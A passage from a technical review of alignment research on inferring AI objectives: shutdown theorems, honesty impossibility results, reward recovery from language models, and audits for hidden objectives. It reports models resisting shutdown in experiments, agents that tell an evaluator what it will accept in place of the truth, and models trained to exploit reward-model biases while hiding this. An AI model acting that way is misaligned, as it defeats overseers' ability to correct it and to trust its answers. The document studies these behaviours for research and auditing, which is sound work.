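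Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge that the agent may not learn a goal at all, and that the random draw is a simplifying assumption. *The Veto Variable* (2026) says their result "moves the idealization from optimality to training-compatibility rather than discharging it". Krakovna and Kramar also list as limits finite sets of states and actions, non-negative rewards, a high discount factor and a complete break between the new situation and the training states.

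If rewards can be negative, the swap may not stop the agent from shutting down. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 0, while a room and the corridor outside it each have −1, and the agent must alternate between the two. After we swap the rewards of shutdown and the room, the agent still gets −1 for every visit to the corridor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going to the room is worth about −4.7 and shutdown is worth −1, so the agent still shuts down.

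### What shutdown experiments add

Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues on thirteen language models. The models had to solve a series of maths problems, and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three of them, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown, meaning they managed to answer further questions, between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

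In a follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, three models completely stopped resisting when the instructions explained that they could comply by requesting the next problem. Thorstad concludes that the original results provide little evidence that models would resist a clear request made for good reasons. He adds that the experiment covered only one task, in which the models could do no significant harm.

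The differences between models in these experiments, and the large effect of a single instruction, suggest that behaviour around shutdown depends heavily on what a model has learned about instructions, which a count of reward functions leaves out. However, the experiments were not designed to test the theorem, and the models may well have seen similar situations in training.

Designers can also try to change what training selects. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between episodes of different lengths. The agents learned to choose randomly between short and long episodes, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. Such an agent would have no reason to prefer a long stay in a room to an early shutdown, and the swap argument relies on that preference. Thorstad objects that an indifferent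 agent often gives up coins it could have collected in a longer episode. Whether the indifference would survive in unfamiliar situations also depends on what training selects.

### Honest answers that nobody can check

Friedl and colleagues consider a system that answers questions about things its developers cannot observe. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the system considers most likely. For example, a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally be honest but wrong.

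Friedl and colleagues prove that honest answers and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable system with enough information, in almost all environments where the answers affect only the system's own score. We might therefore hope to train honesty by rewarding correct answers to questions that developers can check.

The difficulty is what the system will do with the other questions. Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. This goal-environment ambiguity is the same idea as Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability, applied to the learner. The definition compares complete sets of optimal policies, so it accounts for the actions an agent passes up and avoids the gap in the shutdown proof.

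In Friedl and colleagues' main example, an agent learns to say whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples and never makes a mistake, so the goal of reporting whether the code is correct and the goal of predicting the engineer's label fit the training equally well. They call an agent with the second goal an evaluation simulator.

Suppose we then give the agent 1,000 new pieces of code, 200 of which contain bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. A capable honest agent labels all 1,000 correctly, but the engineer agrees with only 800 of its answers. The evaluation simulator labels 800 correctly, and the engineer agrees with all 1,000 of its answers. An audit by the same engineer would favour the simulator, and so would further training on the engineer's new labels.

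A separate theorem covers training in which the evaluator makes mistakes. If the mistakes are learnable, every agent that is optimal for the training reward is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect. If the engineer mislabels 10% of examples at random, the best prediction of the label is still the truth. But if the engineer always overlooks one type of bug, an agent must learn to overlook it too to get the highest reward.

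### What indifference assumes

The result is weaker when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. It follows from a general lemma about a training strategy that may produce any agent optimal for the training reward on the training distributions. The lemma states that this strategy may produce an agent that misgeneralizes if the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and another goal that leads to much worse results elsewhere.

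The proof uses an agent that is optimal for the other goal everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for the intended goal in training, so by assumption the strategy may produce it. Outside the training distributions, it performs badly on the intended goal.

The impossibility theorem applies this to question answering. If an evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some outside it, a training strategy that does not favor one capable agent over another may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

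Most of the theorem's conclusion follows from its definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues define a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. A strategy that produced an honest agent every time could therefore still count as indifferent if the developers could not know this beforehand. The theorem's main contribution is to show that an evaluation simulator is always among the agents that such developers have to consider.

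The theorem does not establish the broader claim in the paper's abstract, that no feedback-based strategy depending only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. Even when feedback depends only on behaviour, the network and the training algorithm could reliably favour honest agents. Training in CoinRun, for example, repeatedly favoured one of two goals that its rewards did not distinguish. Anyone who knew of this tendency beforehand could not have called the strategy indifferent.

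Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables. Without this assumption, it may be unclear what an honest answer would be, since a question could refer to something that has no counterpart in the agent's model of the world.

### From theorems to forecasts

Krakovna and Kramar obtain a proportion by assuming a distribution over goals, whereas Friedl and colleagues assume no distribution and show only that a bad outcome is possible. An indifferent strategy could also produce an honest agent, and the theorem gives no reason to think either outcome is more likely. Applying their lemma to shutdown would show only that training may produce an agent that avoids shutdown.

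To turn either result into a forecast, we would need to know how often training selects each kind of goal. For shutdown, researchers could train many agents in an environment with no shutdown option, then offer them the option and count how many take it. Changing the random seed, the network and the training tasks would show how much the proportion depends on each. Varying how often the agents ended a task in training when they could have continued would be particularly useful, because in the desk example this changed the answer from mostly avoiding shutdown to mostly accepting it.

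To test for honesty, researchers need questions that they can answer but the evaluator cannot. They could plant subtle bugs in code, train agents only on examples that the engineer labels correctly, and then test them on the planted bugs. If 20 independent runs all produced agents that reported the bugs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the proportion of runs that produce evaluation simulators would be about 14%. That limit would apply only to agents trained and tested in the same way. To extend it to questions that no human can answer, we would need a reason to think agents treat those questions like the planted bugs.

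Friedl and colleagues suggest studying how honesty generalizes from easy questions to hard ones, and using evidence from inside the network as feedback. If developers could tell from a network's internal activity whether it was assessing the code's correctness or predicting what the engineer would say, they could reject the evaluation simulators. Their training strategy would then no longer be indifferent, and the impossibility theorem would not apply to it.

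## Recovering the objectives of language models

Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score highly on the reward model. A penalty keeps the language model close to a reference model, usually the same network before this stage of training. Because of this penalty, an observer who has both models can work out the reward almost exactly if training reaches its optimum.

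### Reading the reward off two models

Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the reference model answers prompt $x$ with $y$. For each prompt, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\dfrac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$,

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference model gave every answer the same probability, the penalty would amount to an entropy bonus, and the optimum would be an ordinary soft-optimal policy with temperature $\beta$.

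To find the optimum in general, consider the policy

$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \dfrac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$,

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$r(x,y) = \beta\log\dfrac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$.

If we substitute this for $r$ in the objective, the reference model cancels and leaves

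$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\dfrac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right]$.

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The expectation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimum, and the formula for $r$ solves the observer's problem. The reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

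*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the formula to train a language model without a separate reward model. The method adjusts the language model until its log-ratios fit people's comparisons. The prompt term cancels because each comparison depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, with rewards of 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of B against A by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

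| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Trained model | $\beta$ × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90% | 54.9% | −0.247 |
| B | 1 | 10% | 45.1% | 0.753 |

The last column differs from the rewards by 0.247 in both rows, which is the prompt term.

The trained model still gives answer A more often, although B earns more. An observer who saw only the trained model and assumed the reference model had no preference would infer that A earned about 0.1 more than B. The reference model is part of the behavioural model here, so a wrong assumption about it can reverse the inferred ranking of the answers. The observer also needs to know $\beta$, because it sets the scale of the inferred reward, as an agent's temperature does.

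### What the prompt term leaves open

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ by a function of the prompt alone. They prove that equivalent rewards lead to the same human comparisons and the same optimal policy, and that every equivalence class contains a reward that is purely a log-ratio.

Adding a function of the prompt resembles potential shaping, which shifts the return of every trajectory from a given starting state by the same amount. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, make the connection exact by treating each token, a word or piece of a word, as a separate action. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and each action adds a token to the end. Without discounting, the log-ratio for a single token satisfies

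$\beta\log\dfrac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$,

where $V$ is the best achievable return from a state, penalty included. The right-hand side is the token's reward with $V$ as a shaping potential. Summed over a whole answer, the potentials cancel except at the start, where $V$ equals $\beta\log Z(x)$.

The log-ratios of individual tokens can therefore be misleading about where the reward came from. Suppose answer B has two tokens. The first distinguishes it from A, the second always follows the first, and the reward of 1 is given only after the second. The log-ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, is then 0.753 for the first token and 0 for the second.

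The prompt term is harmless as long as the model cannot influence which prompts it receives. In a longer conversation it can, because the user's next message depends on the model's last answer. For example, a reward might add 5 to every answer whenever the user is angry. This bonus has no effect on behaviour when the model is trained on single answers, but a planner that pursued the same reward across a whole conversation could gain by making the user angry.

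### Every language model fits some reward

The formula in *Direct Preference Optimization* does not establish that the network contains a representation of the reward, although the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", may suggest that it contains one. Rafailov and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that any language model is optimal for some token-level reward. If developers trained a model to imitate pirate stories, its log-ratio to the original model would be a reward for talking like a pirate, even though the training involved no reinforcement learning.

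The log-ratio describes how two policies differ, so, like any reward computed from behaviour alone, it provides no information about an internal objective. It matches the training reward only where training came close to the optimum. The formula still gives a reward for a prompt unlike any in training, but that reward only describes what the model does on that prompt.

### Fitting a simpler reward

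The log-ratio is no easier to interpret than the two models that define it, and an auditor may not have access to their probabilities. Researchers have therefore tried to fit a separate reward to text that the models produce. In an early attempt, *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) used RLHF to train two Pythia models, small open language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text. It then froze the original network's internal features and trained a linear layer on top to score non-toxic text above toxic text by a wide margin, as in Ng and Russell's approach.

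The inferred rewards correctly classified 84.15% of sentences from a public collection of toxic and harmless comments for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. This accuracy measures agreement with toxicity labels, not with the training reward. The inferred rewards scored slightly higher than the training reward, so they were not faithful copies of it. The observers had also decided beforehand that the objective concerned toxicity, since they fitted the reward to a balanced set of toxic and non-toxic sentences.

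RLHF had also barely changed the larger model. Its probability of producing toxic text on a set of test prompts fell from 23.65% to 22.16%, whereas the smaller model's fell from 12.38% to 6.71%. The larger model's higher accuracy may therefore reflect better features for recognising toxicity and have little to do with what RLHF had taught it.

In a more direct test, Joselowitz and colleagues retrained the original models with the inferred rewards. The probability of toxic text fell to 6.15% for the smaller model and 22.29% for the larger one, close to the results of the first round of RLHF. The inferred rewards were good enough to reproduce this aspect of the RLHF models' behaviour.

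Fitting the reward for 60 epochs also produced 60 different rewards. Eight of these classified text about equally well but scored it quite differently. Some penalised toxic text heavily, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because it could reflect the range of human preferences. But all 60 rewards were fitted to the behaviour of one model trained on one reward, so the variety does not come from differences between people. Some of the differences may also be superficial. Scoring toxic text 0 and harmless text 10 looks more lenient than scoring them −10 and 0, but the two rewards differ only by a constant and so imply the same policy.

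### What a narrow posterior shows

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) measure the ambiguity by inferring a probability distribution over rewards of the form $\theta\cdot\phi(y)$, where $\phi(y)$ is a list of fixed features of an answer $y$ and $\theta$ is a list of unknown weights. Their data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from a model before RLHF and one from the same model after it. They assume that the probability that the post-RLHF answer is preferred is a logistic function of its reward minus the other answer's reward.

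This assumption has the right form if RLHF reached its optimum. In the example with two answers, suppose we take one answer from each model, get an A and a B, and have to guess which came from the trained model. The odds that the trained model gave B are $e^2$ to 1, a probability of about 88%. Even an observer who knew the true reward would guess wrong in about 12% of these pairs, so a pairwise accuracy well below 100% does not necessarily mean that the inferred reward is poor.

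The models ranged from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and the main task was again to reduce toxicity. Pairwise accuracy was 75.2% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 77.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. In a second task, which rewarded helpfulness, accuracy was about 73% for both.

Bou and colleagues split the data into five batches and used the distribution inferred from each as the prior for the next. They measured the remaining ambiguity by the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix, which falls as the distribution occupies less volume. For the smaller Llama model, this was −196 with one round of inference and −897 with five. Pairwise accuracy barely changed, at 76.0% and 75.2%.

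When a reward has thousands of weights, a small narrowing in each one produces a large fall in volume. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 dimensions of this model's hidden states, the fall here means that the standard deviation of a typical weight shrinks by only about 16%. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same result however the data are split, so the narrowing must come from additional data or from the approximation that Bou and colleagues use.

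Data from a narrow distribution can also lead an observer to infer the wrong objective. Suppose RLHF has taught a model to avoid toxicity, and it chooses the shorter answer in 70% of pairs because toxic answers tend to be long. If length is the observer's only feature, the inferred weight on brevity will be about 0.85, with a standard error of 0.22 after 100 pairs and 0.02 after 10,000. The extra data makes the observer more confident in the wrong objective, and the observer would wrongly predict that the model prefers a short insult to a long, harmless reply.

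If the features included both length and toxicity, and the two always went together in the data, the distribution would stay wide in the direction that trades one off against the other. The width can show this ambiguity because both candidate rewards are in the class being considered, but it can't show that the class leaves out the right reward. For example, Bou and colleagues score an answer without reference to its prompt, so a refusal in the same words gets the same score whether the request was dangerous or harmless. No reward in their class could favour that refusal only for dangerous requests.

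They also check whether the inferred reward is more uncertain for unfamiliar text, and find a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of an answer's reward and its distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the set-up, because the variance of a linear reward is a weighted sum of the squared features, and after standardisation that sum is a measure of distance from the average answer.

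The evidence from retraining is more persuasive. Reinforcement learning with the reward inferred in the first round produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which contained no toxic words but did not answer the prompt. With rewards from later rounds, the answers stayed fluent and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. The later rewards were therefore more useful for this task, though other rewards might also have worked.

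### Concentrating on the hard cases

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to reduce the ambiguity by giving more weight to pairs of answers that the inferred reward gets wrong or can barely separate. They used four small models (135 to 410 million parameters) and 20,000 pairs for each model family. When they retrained a model with the resulting reward, about 6% of its answers were toxic, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward.

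They prove that demanding a wider margin on these hard pairs shrinks the set of rewards that fit. Any additional constraint does this, even a mistaken one, so the smaller set can lie further from the truth. In the example with two answers, the pairs that the true reward gets wrong are the 12% in which the reference model gave the better answer by chance. A method that concentrates on such pairs may correct the reward in the wrong direction. Patel and colleagues reduce the weight on hard pairs during training to limit the effect of noise.

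Their results for Pythia-410M suggest the concern is real. In the table, AUC is the probability that the inferred reward ranks a random harmless text above a random toxic one. STARC distance compares the inferred and true rewards after removing differences of scale and offset. It ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 2. All three methods use the maximum-entropy version of IRL.

| Method | AUC | STARC distance |
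|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Hard pairs chosen with the true toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Hard pairs chosen by the inferred reward's own margins | 0.922 | 0.822 |

In these figures, the version without labels classifies best but matches the true reward worst, although Patel and colleagues write that it comes closest to the true reward. The version that matches better needs labels that an auditor looking for an unknown objective would not have.

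### Reconstructing known reward models

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) build their method directly on the log-ratio formula. For each prompt, they take one answer from the model after RLHF and four from the model before RLHF, and train a network to pick out the post-RLHF answer. They prove that the best such network equals the reward up to a function of the prompt. The method needs only samples from the two models, not their probabilities.

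Beigi and colleagues tested their method on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models and 50,000 sets of answers. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on 84% to 88% of pairwise comparisons. When the original model was trained on an inferred reward, another language model chose its answers over those of the first RLHF model in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

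Training on the same samples with direct preference optimisation, which produces no separate reward, reproduced the behaviour slightly better. Close imitation therefore does not by itself show that a method has found the model's objective. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and say they need only a reward that explains how RLHF changed the behaviour, not the exact training reward.

They want a separate reward so that they can examine its components. They use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's internal activity as a sum of a few recurring features, and look for features that contribute unusually strongly to answers known to exploit the reward model. In one case they found 22 such features, connected with wordiness, repetition, needless caveats and padding. In another case, retraining with a penalty on features of this kind cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4%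 to 8.2%.

This could be quite useful for repairing a model. However, the features belong to the separately trained reward network, so they describe how the two models' answers differ, not what the language model represents. The method also needs perhaps 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour, so the auditor must already have some idea of what is wrong.

All four studies judge an inferred reward largely by how well it matches the training reward or reproduces its effects. This measures success only if the trained model adopted the training reward. If the model had learned a proxy, as the CoinRun agent did, a method that correctly inferred the proxy would score worse than one that returned the training reward.

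### Audits of models with planted objectives

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model an unusual objective, then asked other researchers to find it. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, and finally to avoid revealing that it did so.

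The model also exploited biases that it had only read about. This is better evidence of an objective than success in training, because the objective "do whatever reward models favour" predicted the model's behaviour in new cases, whereas a list of separately trained habits would not have.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the model had acquired it. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches through the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find the objective. One team's failure is not enough to show that the objective could not be found from behaviour alone. The other teams' success also depended partly on documents that described the biases in plain English, and most observers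 in IRL have nothing comparable.

*AuditBench* (2026) extends this approach to 56 language models with implanted behaviours, some subtle and some obvious, and uses an AI agent as the auditor. The agent did best with tools that only query the model, particularly ones that call other models to generate varied prompts. Tools that examine the model's internals could help, but less. Some tools that performed well on their own failed to improve the agent's results, so part of the difficulty was using the evidence they produced.

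These findings do not necessarily conflict with those of Marks and colleagues, whose successful teams had both the training data and the weights and were looking for one elaborate objective. An agent looking for many different behaviours may gain more from trying a wide range of prompts.

Success in *AuditBench* also depended heavily on how the researchers implanted the behaviour. Models that learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and training against confession made auditing harder still. One possible reason the document-trained models were easier to audit is that they had read descriptions of their own behaviour, which an auditor may be able to draw out. An objective that arises by accident in ordinary training might come with no such description, so in that respect the models trained on demonstrations may be the more realistic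 test.

### The same responses under different instructions

The prompt matters in training as well as in audits. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to supply insecure code to users who had not asked for it. The model then began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect almost disappeared when the researchers kept the same code but changed the users' requests to say that the insecure code was for a security class.

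Two papers later that year, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a technique. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained a model on answers in Spanish and all capital letters. If the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later wrote in capitals but mostly in English when the instruction was absent. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues found that an instruction works better the more strongly it brings out the unwanted behaviour before training.

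The log-ratio formula suggests why. Suppose the original model answers in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it, and training raises both figures to 99%. Without the instruction, the odds of Spanish rise by a factor of 9,801, which corresponds to a reward of about $9.2\beta$ for Spanish over English. With the instruction, they rise by a factor of only 5.2, or about $1.7\beta$ of reward, because the model already answered mostly in Spanish and training had much less to change. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that an instruction makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure for a general change in the model.

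The same responses lead to different behaviour in these experiments, which is consistent with the invariance theorems. The instruction is part of the prompt, and the prompt is part of the state, so the two training sets show the model what to do in different states. None of the theorems implies that they should have the same effect. Behaviour in states with the instruction does not constrain the reward in states without it, unless we assume that the rewards are related.

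The experiments count against the common shortcut of describing what a model learned by scoring its responses without their prompts, because such a reward would give both training sets identical scores. The experiments also show that the relation between one state and another depends on the learner. The formula does not require a model trained with the instruction to return to English without it. A network could have learned to write Spanish in general, but the results suggest that training tied much of the Spanish to the instruction.

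An audit that never includes the instruction could therefore miss the trait. The most effective tools in *AuditBench* tried many different prompts, which gives the auditor a better chance of finding those that bring out the trait.
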